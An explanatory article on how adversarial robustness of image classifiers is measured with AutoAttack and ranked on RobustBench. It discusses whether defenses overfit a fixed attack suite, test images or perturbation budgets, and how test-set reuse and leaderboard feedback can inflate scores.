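# Fixed attack suites and robustness leaderboards: can defenses overfit them?

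## How adversarial robustness is measured and ranked

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The standard case is an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, changing every colour value in a photograph of a cat by a barely noticeable amount can make the classifier label it a truck. Researchers have published thousands of papers on adversarial examples, and many of the defenses they proposed failed as soon as someone attacked them more carefully than their inventors had. The field needed a common test, and since 2020 it has mostly relied on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack algorithms that evaluators run unchanged on every defense. A public leaderboard called RobustBench ranks the results.

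A test known in advance can lose its value, because people may tune their defenses, on purpose or not, until the defenses pass. Whether that has happened to AutoAttack depends a good deal on what AutoAttack and RobustBench measure.

### Perturbations and budgets

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs that each belong to one of ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Each number takes one of 256 levels, which researchers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, which is a list of 3,072 small changes.

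Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation with a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, the usual one for CIFAR-10, the attacker can spread the change evenly, moving each colour value by about 2.3 steps. The attacker can also move a single value by half its full range and leave the rest unchanged, which an L-infinity budget of 8/255 would not allow.

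The budget is one part of the threat model, which specifies how an attacker may change the input and what the attacker knows. RobustBench assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the whole model, including its weights, and can therefore calculate how a tiny change in any pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs.

### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, give the definition in words. In symbols, for n test images x with correct labels y, a classifier f that gives each class c a score, and a set Δ of allowed perturbations, it reads:

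$$\mathrm{RA}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\arg\max_{c} f(x_i+\delta)_c=y_i\ \text{ for every }\delta\in\Delta\Big\}$$

Exact robust accuracy is hard to compute because it depends on how a model classifies every permitted version of each image. At 8/255 each colour value has up to 17 permitted settings, so a single CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 to the power of 3,072 permitted versions, a number with nearly 3,800 digits and far too many to try. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy for such norm-bounded sets is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known algorithm solves all cases in a reasonable time. Exact solvers exist, but they do not scale to networks of useful size.

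Evaluators can bound robust accuracy from above and below. An attack is a search for a perturbation that changes the model's answer. Finding one shows that the model is not robust on that image, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is robust, because a better search might have succeeded. Counting every image that survives the attack as robust therefore gives an upper bound. The attack gap is this bound minus the exact robust accuracy on the same images, and it can never be negative. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed perturbation changes the model's answer on a given image. The model may still be robust where the proof fails, so the share of certified images is a lower bound.

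For a few models, the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy nearly meet. One entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a small network trained to be easy to certify, has 32.24% provable robust accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its attack gap is at most 0.4 percentage points. That training also lowers its clean accuracy to 44.73%. For networks not trained for certification, certified accuracy tends to be far below the true robust accuracy, which is why Croce and colleagues report only upper bounds. Every rank on their leaderboard therefore depends on how well an attack search did.

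### Projected gradient descent

The basic search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly. PGD holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Each round has two moves. The attacker computes the gradient, which gives for every colour value the direction in which the loss rises, and takes a step that way; under an L-infinity budget this means moving every value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Then the attacker projects the result back into the allowed set, which for L-infinity just means clipping any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the valid range. With S for the allowed set, P for the projection, L for the loss and η for the step size, one round is

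$$x^{(k+1)}=P_S\big(x^{(k)}+\eta\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla L(x^{(k)})\big)$$

In 2018, Madry and colleagues made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack and training against it the standard defense. In this defense, called adversarial training, the developer runs PGD on the training images and teaches the network to classify the results correctly. Croce and colleagues reported that the best entries on the leaderboard were still variants of adversarial training.

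PGD can fail in ways that make a defense look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), who introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify two causes: the step size, which the user has to guess and which strongly affects the result, and the usual loss, cross-entropy. A broader problem, gradient masking, underlies both: a model's gradients can be useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist all around the image.

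### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted an evaluation that gives the same result whoever runs it, so they fixed every setting in advance. Two of its four attacks are repaired versions of PGD, and the other two search for adversarial examples in quite different ways.

The repaired algorithm, APGD (for Auto-PGD), chooses its own step size. It starts with a step of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole allowed region, and shortens it when progress stalls. In the standard run of 100 iterations, it checks progress at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size was left unchanged at the last checkpoint and the best loss found has not improved since. After halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. Each update also adds a quarter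 of the previous move as momentum. This schedule lets the algorithm explore with long steps before refining with short ones, and the user sets only the number of iterations. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of its losses were to PGD with a very large fixed step, on defenses that mask their gradients.

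AutoAttack first runs APGD with the cross-entropy loss, once, from a single starting point. The loss is a function of the logits, the raw scores z that a network gives the classes before converting them to probabilities p:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y)=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_{j}e^{z_j}$$

Cross-entropy's weakness is that its gradient depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 doesn't change the model's decisions, but it moves the probability of the winning class very close to 1. The gradient of the loss contains the factor p − 1 for the correct class and the tiny probabilities of the others, so it rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrate this on a published CIFAR-10 defense by Atzmon and colleagues, whose gradients were zero in almost every coordinate until they divided the logits by a constant. On that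 model, which has a clean accuracy of 81.30%, APGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 79.67%, while the full suite lowered it to 40.22%.

For the second component they therefore replaced the loss. The difference-of-logits ratio, DLR, is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=\frac{\max_{j\neq y}z_j-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where the bracketed subscripts (1) and (3) mark the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the score of the strongest rival minus that of the correct class, so the loss turns positive exactly when the model gets the image wrong. Rescaling has no effect because every term is a difference of logits: multiplying all of them by a positive constant multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction alike, and the constant cancels. Adding a constant to all of them changes neither difference. Take logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the first class correct. The DLR loss is (3−5)/(5−1),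 or −0.5. Multiply the logits by 100 and it is −200/400, still −0.5, whereas the probability left over for the wrong classes drops to around 10 to the power of −87, which single-precision arithmetic stores as zero.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which pushes the image toward one chosen wrong class t:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y)=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac{1}{2}(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})}$$

The denominator was changed because the loss could otherwise get stuck at −1. If the target were the third-ranked class and the model were still right, the numerator would be exactly minus the old denominator, whatever the attacker did. The suite runs APGD on this loss nine times, once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. Targeting helped on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In the documentation of *AutoAttack* (2020), Croce and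 Hein date the switch to targeted attacks to August 2020, so later defenses faced the suite from that month.

The third component, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, whereas PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed budget. Evaluators count a success if FAB's perturbation fits within the budget. FAB uses gradients of the logits to approximate the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the model's answer switches, as a flat plane. The targeted version uses only the boundary between the correct class and one target class, and it also runs against nine targets.

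Square Attack, the last component, is a black-box random search that uses no gradients. It proposes square-shaped changes to the image, checks the model's scores, and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries. It has less information than the other attacks and is weaker on most CIFAR-10 models, but the suite includes it for the exceptions. One is a defense by Xiao and colleagues that makes the network's output jump discontinuously, which makes its gradients unreliable. FAB found no adversarial examples against it, so robust accuracy stayed at the clean accuracy of 79.28%. Targeted APGD reduced it to 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

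That case is extreme, but each of the other attacks also fell behind on some models. Croce and Hein recorded each component's largest shortfall against the best single attack across all their deterministic models. It was 89 percentage points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB, and under 12 for targeted APGD. No component is reliable alone, but together they reduced robust accuracy below the published figure for nearly every defense in that first test.

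### Scoring by the worst case: ten images

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. To save time, the attacks run one after another, each only on the images that every earlier attack failed on. Suppose a model classifies ten test images and gets the tenth wrong before any attack.

| Step | Runs on images | Breaks | Survivors | Accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1–10 | (10 is already wrong) | 1–9 | 90% |
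| APGD, cross-entropy | 1–9 | 1, 2, 3 | 4–9 | 60% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 4–9 | 4, 5 | 6–9 | 40% |
| FAB, targeted | 6–9 | none | 6–9 | 40% |
| Square Attack | 6–9 | 6 | 7, 8, 9 | 30% |

The robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 30%. Suppose someone had instead run each attack separately on all nine images, and that cross-entropy APGD broke images 1 to 3, targeted APGD 2 to 5, FAB 2, 4 and 5, and Square Attack 1 and 6. The separate scores would be 60%, 50%, 60% and 70%. Averaging them would give 60%, twice the AutoAttack figure. The researcher Nicholas Carlini criticised an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for making this mistake. Even the best single attack would overstate robustness by 20 points. Real models show the same effect on a smaller scale. On one defense by Wang and Zhang, the strongest single attack, FAB, left 31.19% robust accuracy, and all four together left 29.35%, because they succeeded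 on partly different images.

The 30% is still an upper bound. If image 7 is the only image with a certificate, the exact figure is between 10% and 30%.

In the documentation of *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues try a shortened version of the attack suite on a well-known defended model, using fifty CIFAR-10 images. The model classifies 46 correctly, or 92%. APGD with cross-entropy breaks 19 of those, lowering accuracy to 54%, and APGD with the DLR loss breaks one of the remaining 27, lowering it to 52%. An ordinary PGD attack on the same images lowers accuracy only to 58%. Official CIFAR-10 scores use all 10,000 test images and all four attacks.

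### What a RobustBench entry shows

RobustBench keeps separate rankings for each data set and threat model. The L-infinity budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a related data set with a hundred classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a far larger collection of ordinary photographs. The L2 ranking, for CIFAR-10, uses a budget of 0.5. Croce and colleagues took these budgets from the earlier literature, reasoning that a change of that size should not alter what the picture shows. Further rankings cover fog, blur and similar natural corruptions, and list average accuracy with no attacker involved.

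Most papers cite the CIFAR-10 ranking under L-infinity. In April 2026 it had 99 rows. The top network had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, and the last row was a model with no defense, which scored 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack. Each row gives the paper's title, venue and network architecture, along with the clean accuracy, the accuracy under AutoAttack, and the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure that any evaluation has found for that model. Outside researchers can submit such evaluations. If a submitted evaluation broke image 9 in the toy case, the entry would show 30% under AutoAttack and 20% as best known.

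The rows are ranked by best known accuracy rather than accuracy under AutoAttack. The second-place model, which adds an operation called MeanSparse to the first-place network, has the highest AutoAttack accuracy on the board at 75.28%, but an attack that worked around MeanSparse reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. The CIFAR-100 ranking on RobustBench has a similar pair. The MeanSparse model scores 44.78% under AutoAttack, compared with 42.67% for the leader, but ranks second because its best known accuracy is 42.25%.

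Another column flags evaluations that may be unreliable. The idea came from the defense by Xiao and colleagues. When Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack, a black-box attack, on that model with 30 restarts instead of one, robust accuracy dropped from 18.50% to 7.40%. A black-box attack has strictly less information than a white-box one, so if it does better, something is probably wrong with the gradients. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the white-box attacks have finished. The toy model, which lost an image to Square Attack, would be flagged. However, the flag checks for only this one symptom. A defense built on neural differential equations is flagged, and its robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% under a further attack, but the MeanSparse entry is not flagged, and many older entries are marked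 "unknown".

The last relevant column records whether the developers trained on extra data, which gives a clear advantage. Synthetic images from a generative model generally do not count as extra data, so the first-place network is marked "no" even though it used 300 million of them.

To join the leaderboard, developers need a public paper, which can be a preprint, and a copy of the trained model. They run the benchmark software, which produces a file with the clean and AutoAttack accuracies, and submit the file through a form on the project's code page. The maintainers then repeat the evaluation. Developers who want to keep the model private can send it by e-mail, and it will appear in the ranking but not in the Model Zoo, the project's public collection of downloadable models. Entries without a model can be listed temporarily, marked as unverified, if the developers have run AutoAttack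 themselves. The rules exclude models that have zero gradients, produce random outputs, or run an optimisation while classifying, because no standard attack measures their robustness reliably.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defense, with full knowledge of how it works. The attack on MeanSparse was adaptive, whereas AutoAttack uses frozen settings. The word has an unrelated meaning in the name "fast adaptive boundary" (FAB), an algorithm that is the same for every defense. Croce and colleagues invite adaptive attacks on the models they list, expressly to keep new defenses from adapting too closely to AutoAttack.

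Adaptive reuse is a statistical problem that can arise without an attacker. It happens when researchers choose their next model based on earlier models' scores on the same test set. Each choice leaks a little information about the test images into the design, and after enough rounds a score may overstate how well the model would do on new images. A leaderboard that has scored every entry on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images since 2020 is exposed to this problem whether its attacks are strong or weak.

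## Overfitting to test points, to an attack and to a threat model

A leaderboard score can overstate robustness because the test images have been reused or because the attack is weak, and researchers call both problems overfitting. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs et al., 2019) examined whether nearly a decade of work on the same test images had overfitted them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov et al., 2017) applied the word to networks that had learned to resist one particular attack. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber et al., 2018) applied it to a network that resists L-infinity perturbations but not L2 ones. The question of whether defenses overfit AutoAttack can therefore be about the test images, the attack or the threat model, and evidence about one often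 has no bearing on the others.

### Two errors in one score

Someone reading a leaderboard wants to know how often a model would hold up on new images. Let D be the distribution the images come from, and R(D) the model's true robust accuracy on it, which is the chance that it would hold on a fresh image. Let R(T) be its exact robust accuracy on a test set T, and M(T) the figure measured with an attack such as AutoAttack. The leaderboard shows only M(T). Its error has two parts:

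$$M(T)-R(D)=\underbrace{\big[M(T)-R(T)\big]}_{\text{attack gap}\,\ge\,0}+\underbrace{\big[R(T)-R(D)\big]}_{\text{test set minus population}}$$

Suppose a model classifies 60% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack. Under a perfect attack, it would classify 56% of the test images correctly and 55% of all images of this kind. The 60% score is then 5 points too high, 4 because AutoAttack misses some adversarial examples and 1 because the test images are easier than average. If the figure for all images were 58% instead, the test images would be harder than average and the two errors would partly cancel, so the score would be only 2 points too high.

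The gap between test set and population can have either sign, and for a model that nobody chose by its score on T, it is only random sampling error. With 10,000 images this error rarely exceeds a percentage point, and a larger test set shrinks it further. The attack gap is never negative, and adding images does not shrink it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues drew this distinction in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), two years before AutoAttack. They noted that an ordinary test score is an unbiased estimate of performance on new data, while a score under attack is biased in the model's favour. They called the attack gap the model's "obscurity" to the attacker. A model is obscure when it has many adversarial examples that the attacker fails to find.

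Recht and colleagues had no attacker to deal with. They collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and asked why ordinary accuracy A fell when they moved from the old test set T to the new one T′. Since they could only imitate the original distribution D, their new images came from a slightly different one, D′. They worked with error rates, but in terms of accuracy their decomposition is

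$$A(T)-A(T')=\underbrace{\big[A(T)-A(D)\big]}_{\text{adaptivity gap}}+\underbrace{\big[A(D)-A(D')\big]}_{\text{distribution gap}}+\underbrace{\big[A(D')-A(T')\big]}_{\text{generalization gap}}$$

The adaptivity gap is the amount adaptive reuse has added to the old score, plus sampling error. The distribution gap comes from a real difference between the two sources of images. The generalization gap is sampling error alone, because no one has tuned a model on T′ yet.

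Now put an attacker in. Write G(T) for the attack gap on T and G(T′) for the gap that the same attack leaves on T′. Then

$$M(T)-M(T')=\big[G(T)-G(T')\big]+\big[R(T)-R(D)\big]+\big[R(D)-R(D')\big]+\big[R(D')-R(T')\big]$$

The last three brackets are Recht and colleagues' terms with exact robust accuracy in place of ordinary accuracy. The new term is the difference between two attack gaps. If the attack misses 15% of images on both the old and new test sets, the term is zero, so a fresh test set does not reveal the attack gap.

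Changing the attack and keeping the images has the opposite effect. If M* and G* belong to a stronger attack,

$$M(T)-M^{*}(T)=G(T)-G^{*}(T)$$

The exact robust accuracy R(T) drops out, and the result does not show whether T resembles the population. A stronger attack, however good, therefore cannot show that developers have fitted their defenses to the test images. It does give a minimum for the weaker attack's gap, because G* cannot be negative.

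Every R in these formulas assumes the same set of allowed perturbations. Changing the budget from 8/255 to 10/255 therefore defines a different quantity rather than correcting R(D), and which one matters depends on what the model is for. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small norm-bounded perturbations as necessary but not sufficient. A model can have an exactly correct score on RobustBench and still fail on changes a person would barely notice.

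### What each check can find

| What the defense fits | Check that reveals it | Checks that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The test images | New images from the same distribution | Stronger attacks and certificates on the old images |
| The attack | A different or stronger attack within the same limits | New images under the same attack |
| The allowed perturbations | Another norm or a larger budget | New images and stronger attacks within the old limits |

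Each check is harder to carry out than the table suggests. The ideal check for overfitting to test images would use a second random sample of the original data that the data set's creators had kept hidden for years. Recht and colleagues knew of no such sample for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so they built new test sets that imitated the originals. When a single model loses accuracy on an imitation, there is no way to tell whether the cause is a difference in distribution or tuning on the old images. The researchers therefore tested many models of different ages. If tuning explained the drops, later models should have lost more accuracy, because their developers had had more time to tune on the old images. Later models lost less, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

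A stronger attack may also be too weak to measure the attack gap accurately. *Evaluating the Evaluators (2025)* describes AttackBench, a benchmark that compares attacks systematically. It runs a pool of attacks on many models and scores each attack by how close it comes to the pool's best result. Suppose three attacks fool a model on some image with changes of 6/255, 7/255 and 9/255. The pool's best result is 6/255, but an evaluation using only the third attack would have counted the image as robust at 8/255.

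Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used this method to build their own combinations of attacks and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 models, using 1,000 images for each. Under L-infinity at the standard budgets, their largest combination did worse than AutoAttack by 0.2 points on average. Under L2, it matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models, with an average improvement of 1.5 points. The largest difference was on an ImageNet model, where AutoAttack left 20.3% robust accuracy and their combination left 15.5%, so AutoAttack overestimated that model's robust accuracy by at least 4.8 points. However, every attack in their pool uses gradients, so a model that masks its gradients could make them all fail.

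Checking whether a defense has overfitted to particular perturbation limits is easier, since the evaluator only has to run attacks under other limits, but the result needs more interpretation. Scionis and colleagues ranked a CIFAR-10 model by Gowal and colleagues first of 20 under L-infinity, the norm its developers had trained it on, but 16th under L2. The low L2 rank doesn't mean the L-infinity score is wrong, and whether it counts against the model depends on whether anyone expected L2 robustness from it.

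### Four hard cases

A program could store the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with their labels, return a stored image's label for any input within 8/255 of that image, and return "cat" for every other input. Provided no two test images with different labels lie within 16/255 of each other, the program's exact robust accuracy on the test set is 100%. The attack gap is zero, the strongest possible attack fails, and a certificate for each image would be valid. On new images the program is right about one time in ten, so the entire 90-point error is a gap between the test set and the population. Recht and colleagues call training on the test set the extreme case of adaptivity, and this program is a robust version of that case. RobustBench's rules would exclude it because its output is flat and they bar models with zero gradients. But a version whose scores fell smoothly with distance from the stored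 image would satisfy that rule and do no better on new images.

A layer that rounds colour values is harder to classify. Suppose it reduces the 256 levels to 8, each 32 steps wide, before the image reaches an ordinary network. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero, but adversarial examples still exist. A change of 8 steps can push any value within 8 steps of a boundary into the next level. If values are evenly spread, that is about half of them, and each moves by 32 steps after rounding. A gradient attack that fails because of the rounding leaves an attack gap, and the gap is the same on new images. Uesato and colleagues demonstrated such a gap with JPEG compression, which also rounds. An ImageNet classifier with compression had 15% accuracy against adversarial images made for the same network without it, but 0% against an attack that estimates gradients by trying small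 random changes.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the same kind of layer works. Nearly every pixel is black (0) or white (1), and the usual L-infinity budget is 0.3. If the layer rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5, a black pixel raised to 0.3 goes back to 0, and a white one lowered to 0.7 goes back to 1. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that rounding the inputs of an ordinary network this way made it about as robust as Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. So zero gradients alone don't prove an attack gap. The evaluator also has to find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed, and on MNIST there are few within this budget. There are more outside it. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated a digit by 20 degrees before attacking it, they fooled both models.

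A model might hold at 8/255 and collapse at 10/255. If its score at 8/255 survives stronger attacks and new images, the score is correct, and the model has fitted the budget. In a close real parallel, Madry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against perturbations of up to 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that. The network used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each of which simply set pixels below some threshold to zero. A perturbation that keeps a dark pixel below the threshold has no effect, while a slightly larger one gets through, which would explain the sharp drop. The network learned these thresholds during training. When the researchers built similar thresholds in by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the resulting models on every test image.

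A sharp drop in accuracy can change which model ranks higher. In Schott and colleagues' tests, a threshold of 0.3 favoured the Madry network, while 0.35 would have favoured a model of their own. Some drop is unavoidable, though. Madry and colleagues point out that a budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image uniformly grey, which defeats every classifier. Scionis and colleagues tested 30 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models under L-infinity and saw only one pair, on ImageNet, change places beyond the standard budget. So the collapse at 10/255 is possible, but it doesn't seem to explain the leading entries' ranks.

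Last, a defense could use a filter that recognizes the traces AutoAttack leaves in an image and sends such images to a second network, which has learned to classify them correctly. Clean images would go to an undefended network. Lorenz and colleagues argued in 2021 that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeats this criticism, so such a filter is plausible. It would work as well on new images as on old ones, so testing on new images would not expose the weakness. Running AutoAttack for longer might not either, since a longer run could leave the same traces. An attacker who knows about the filter can search for perturbations without them. Uesato and colleagues did this against a detector that flagged images to which a generative model assigned low probability. The detector caught 99.7% of standard PGD examples, but it caught none when they adjusted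 the attack to also keep the image's probability high.

Under RobustBench's threat model, where the attacker knows everything about the model, the filter produces only an attack gap. The filter's robustness would be real under a threat model where every attacker runs AutoAttack with its default settings and knows nothing of the filter. The size of an attack gap therefore depends on what the attacker is assumed to know, and that assumption has to be stated beforehand.

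### Three routes to an inflated score

A developer can create an attack gap by design without bad intent, as with the rounding layer or the filter. Many defenses of this kind began as a reasonable idea about removing adversarial noise. Uesato and colleagues suggest that developers ask, before running any attack, whether the planned evaluation would find adversarial examples if the model had them. For JPEG compression it would not have, and developers could have worked this out in advance. A developer can also fit test images by design, for example with a lookup table, but hardly anyone would submit one.

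A defense can also overfit less visibly, by training on the attack. Madry and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on images from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step of the full budget. The larger network then classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly, compared with 90.3% of clean ones. Against PGD with the same budget of 8/255, it scored 0.0%. FGSM produces only one narrow kind of perturbation, and the network had learned to recognize it and infer the correct label from it. Training on a better attack reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The larger network trained on seven-step PGD had 50.0% accuracy against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. The leading entries on RobustBench also use adversarial training, so their training resembles part of AutoAttack more closely than is ideal for a neutral test.

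The third route to overfitting is selection, which can happen without a trick in the design or a weak training attack. A group trains many variants, runs AutoAttack on each and publishes the best. This favours variants that are truly more robust, but also those that happen to do well on these test images or against these attacks. Suppose 20 variants all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, with no attack gap and with independent errors on 10,000 images. Each score then has a standard deviation of about half a point, and the best of the 20 scores will be about 50.9% on average. Real variants make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. Attack gaps that differ between variants would increase it, and because every gap raises the measured score, none offsets another. Selection is also the hardest route to detect from outside, because readers see only the published variant, and nothing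 in its design looks suspicious.

### Whether "overfitting" is the right word for an attack

In statistics, a model overfits when it does better on a sample than on the population the sample came from. That definition suits test images, but AutoAttack is not a random draw from a population of attacks, and robust accuracy is defined by the worst perturbation rather than the average one. So for attacks there is no equivalent of collecting more test images from the same source.

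An attack gap can also arise without fitting. Croce and Hein's first test of AutoAttack already included Xiao and colleagues' defense, whose score fell further once Square Attack had more restarts, so its developers cannot have tuned it against the suite. The ImageNet model with a gap of at least 4.8 points was trained for L-infinity, but its gap is under L2, and RobustBench has no L2 ranking for ImageNet that anyone could have tried to rank highly in. "Obscurity" or plain "attack gap" describes such cases better than "overfitting", because neither term implies how the gap arose.

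There is still a good case for calling this overfitting in the ordinary sense. A fixed attack turns a collection of images into perturbed images that have their own distribution, and the FGSM-trained network learned that distribution and failed on everything else. The remedy is also the same as for ordinary overfitting, since an attack that nobody used during development serves as a held-out test set. Croce and colleagues also warn of the reverse problem, that attack designers have tested so often on the same two well-known defenses that some attacks may have overfitted to them. Scionis and colleagues guarded against this by choosing their attack combinations on 17 models and testing them on 13 others. Scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points.

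An attack gap is overfitting when it came from adjusting defenses to the attack, and a single measured gap cannot show that. Showing this requires a comparison over time, like the one Recht and colleagues made for test images. AutoAttack has been essentially unchanged since August 2020, so if developers have been fitting their defenses to it, a strong attack from outside the suite should find larger gaps in defenses from after that date than in earlier ones. The results would still need careful interpretation, because later defenses also use larger networks and more training data, which could change the gap by themselves.

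## What reusing a test set does to ordinary accuracy

Ordinary accuracy has no attack gap, because one run of the model is enough to check whether it labels an unaltered image correctly. Any systematic error in the score therefore comes from the test images, which makes reuse easiest to study here. Researchers have done so using mathematics, two rebuilt test sets and the records of more than a hundred competitions.

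### Models chosen without looking

Suppose developers settle on k models before anyone looks at the n test images. Each model's score then differs from its accuracy on all images of that kind only by sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that one score is off by more than ε to 2exp(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of the k scores is off by that much is at most k times as large (the union bound). Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from this result. In the notation used so far, with A(T) for accuracy on the test set and A(D) for accuracy on the population, it reads:

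$$\Pr\Big\{\max_{i\le k}|A_i(T)-A_i(D)|>\varepsilon\Big\}\le 2k\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives the worst error to expect:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 1,000 models, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 10.6 and ε is 0.023, so with 95% probability none of the thousand scores is off by more than 2.3 points. The bound is 1.4 points for a single model and 3.0 for a million. Testing many models on the same images therefore increases the possible error only slightly, provided that nobody uses the scores to choose the models.

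### What feedback can do

Adaptive reuse breaks that condition. The union bound must then cover every model the developers might have ended up with, including those they would have tried if the scores had been different. Since a score on n images can take n + 1 values, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, count up to (n + 1)^(k − 1) possible models over k rounds. With 1,000 rounds and 10,000 images, the formula then gives a worst-case error of 68 percentage points, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. This worst-case error grows roughly as √(k/n), compared with √(ln k/n) without adaptive reuse.

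Blum and Hardt showed that the bad case can happen. They considered competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. Participants upload predicted labels for test examples, and the site scores them against hidden true labels. If each label is 0 or 1, a participant who knows nothing about the task can upload k lists of coin flips, keep those that score at least half right, and take their majority vote on each example.

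With 10,000 labels, a random list scores 50%, give or take half a point, and the lists that score above 50% average about 50.4%. Their mistakes are independent, so a majority vote cancels many of the mistakes and adds up the small advantages. For example, if three lists each get three out of five labels right, their majority can get four right, provided their mistakes fall mostly on different examples. Starting with 1,000 random lists, the vote scores about 57%, and with 10,000 it scores about 71%. On any other examples it scores 50%, because the labels in every list are random.

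Blum and Hardt prove that this trick inflates the score by at least a constant times √(k/n), so the pessimistic formula is about right for a participant who sets out to exploit the leaderboard. They also simulated the trick with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which the leaderboard used. When the leaderboard reported scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle's did, the score was strongly inflated, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance.

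Combining the models that happened to score well into an ensemble is the closest common practice to voting over coin flips, which nobody uses to develop image classifiers. Mania and colleagues point out the resemblance.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, an algorithm called the Ladder, releases less information. It compares each submission's score with the participant's best released score so far. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the Ladder releases it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best. With a margin of 1 point, it would report successive scores of 60.0, 60.4, 60.9 and 61.3 as 60, 60, 60 and 61. The participant never learns that the second submission beat the first by 0.4 points, and the majority vote depends on differences of that size.

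With a 1-point margin, a score can improve at most about a hundred times, however many models the participant submits. Every other submission returns a number the participant already had. This leaves far fewer possible histories of feedback, and the union bound only has to cover the models those histories could lead to. For 1,000 submissions on 10,000 images, Blum and Hardt's theorem, with the best choice of margin, keeps the released score within about 16 points of the true best. For a million submissions, the bound is still only about 19 points. These guarantees are loose and cover only the best model so far. The Ladder did much better in the simulated attack, where its error stayed within what chance alone would produce.

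The Ladder also changes the rankings little in an honest competition. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin from a significance test. A few neighbouring teams in the top ten swapped places, but none of the differences from Kaggle's own ranking was statistically significant. A participant with several accounts can get around the mechanism to some extent. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves that the Ladder's error stays small if the number of test examples grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

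Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow something like the Ladder without meaning to. A group that ignores every score except those that clearly beat the previous best gets little more information than the Ladder would give it. RobustBench doesn't limit information this way. It publishes accuracies to a hundredth of a percentage point, which is one image in 10,000, and because the CIFAR-10 test labels are public, developers can score their own models as often as they like.

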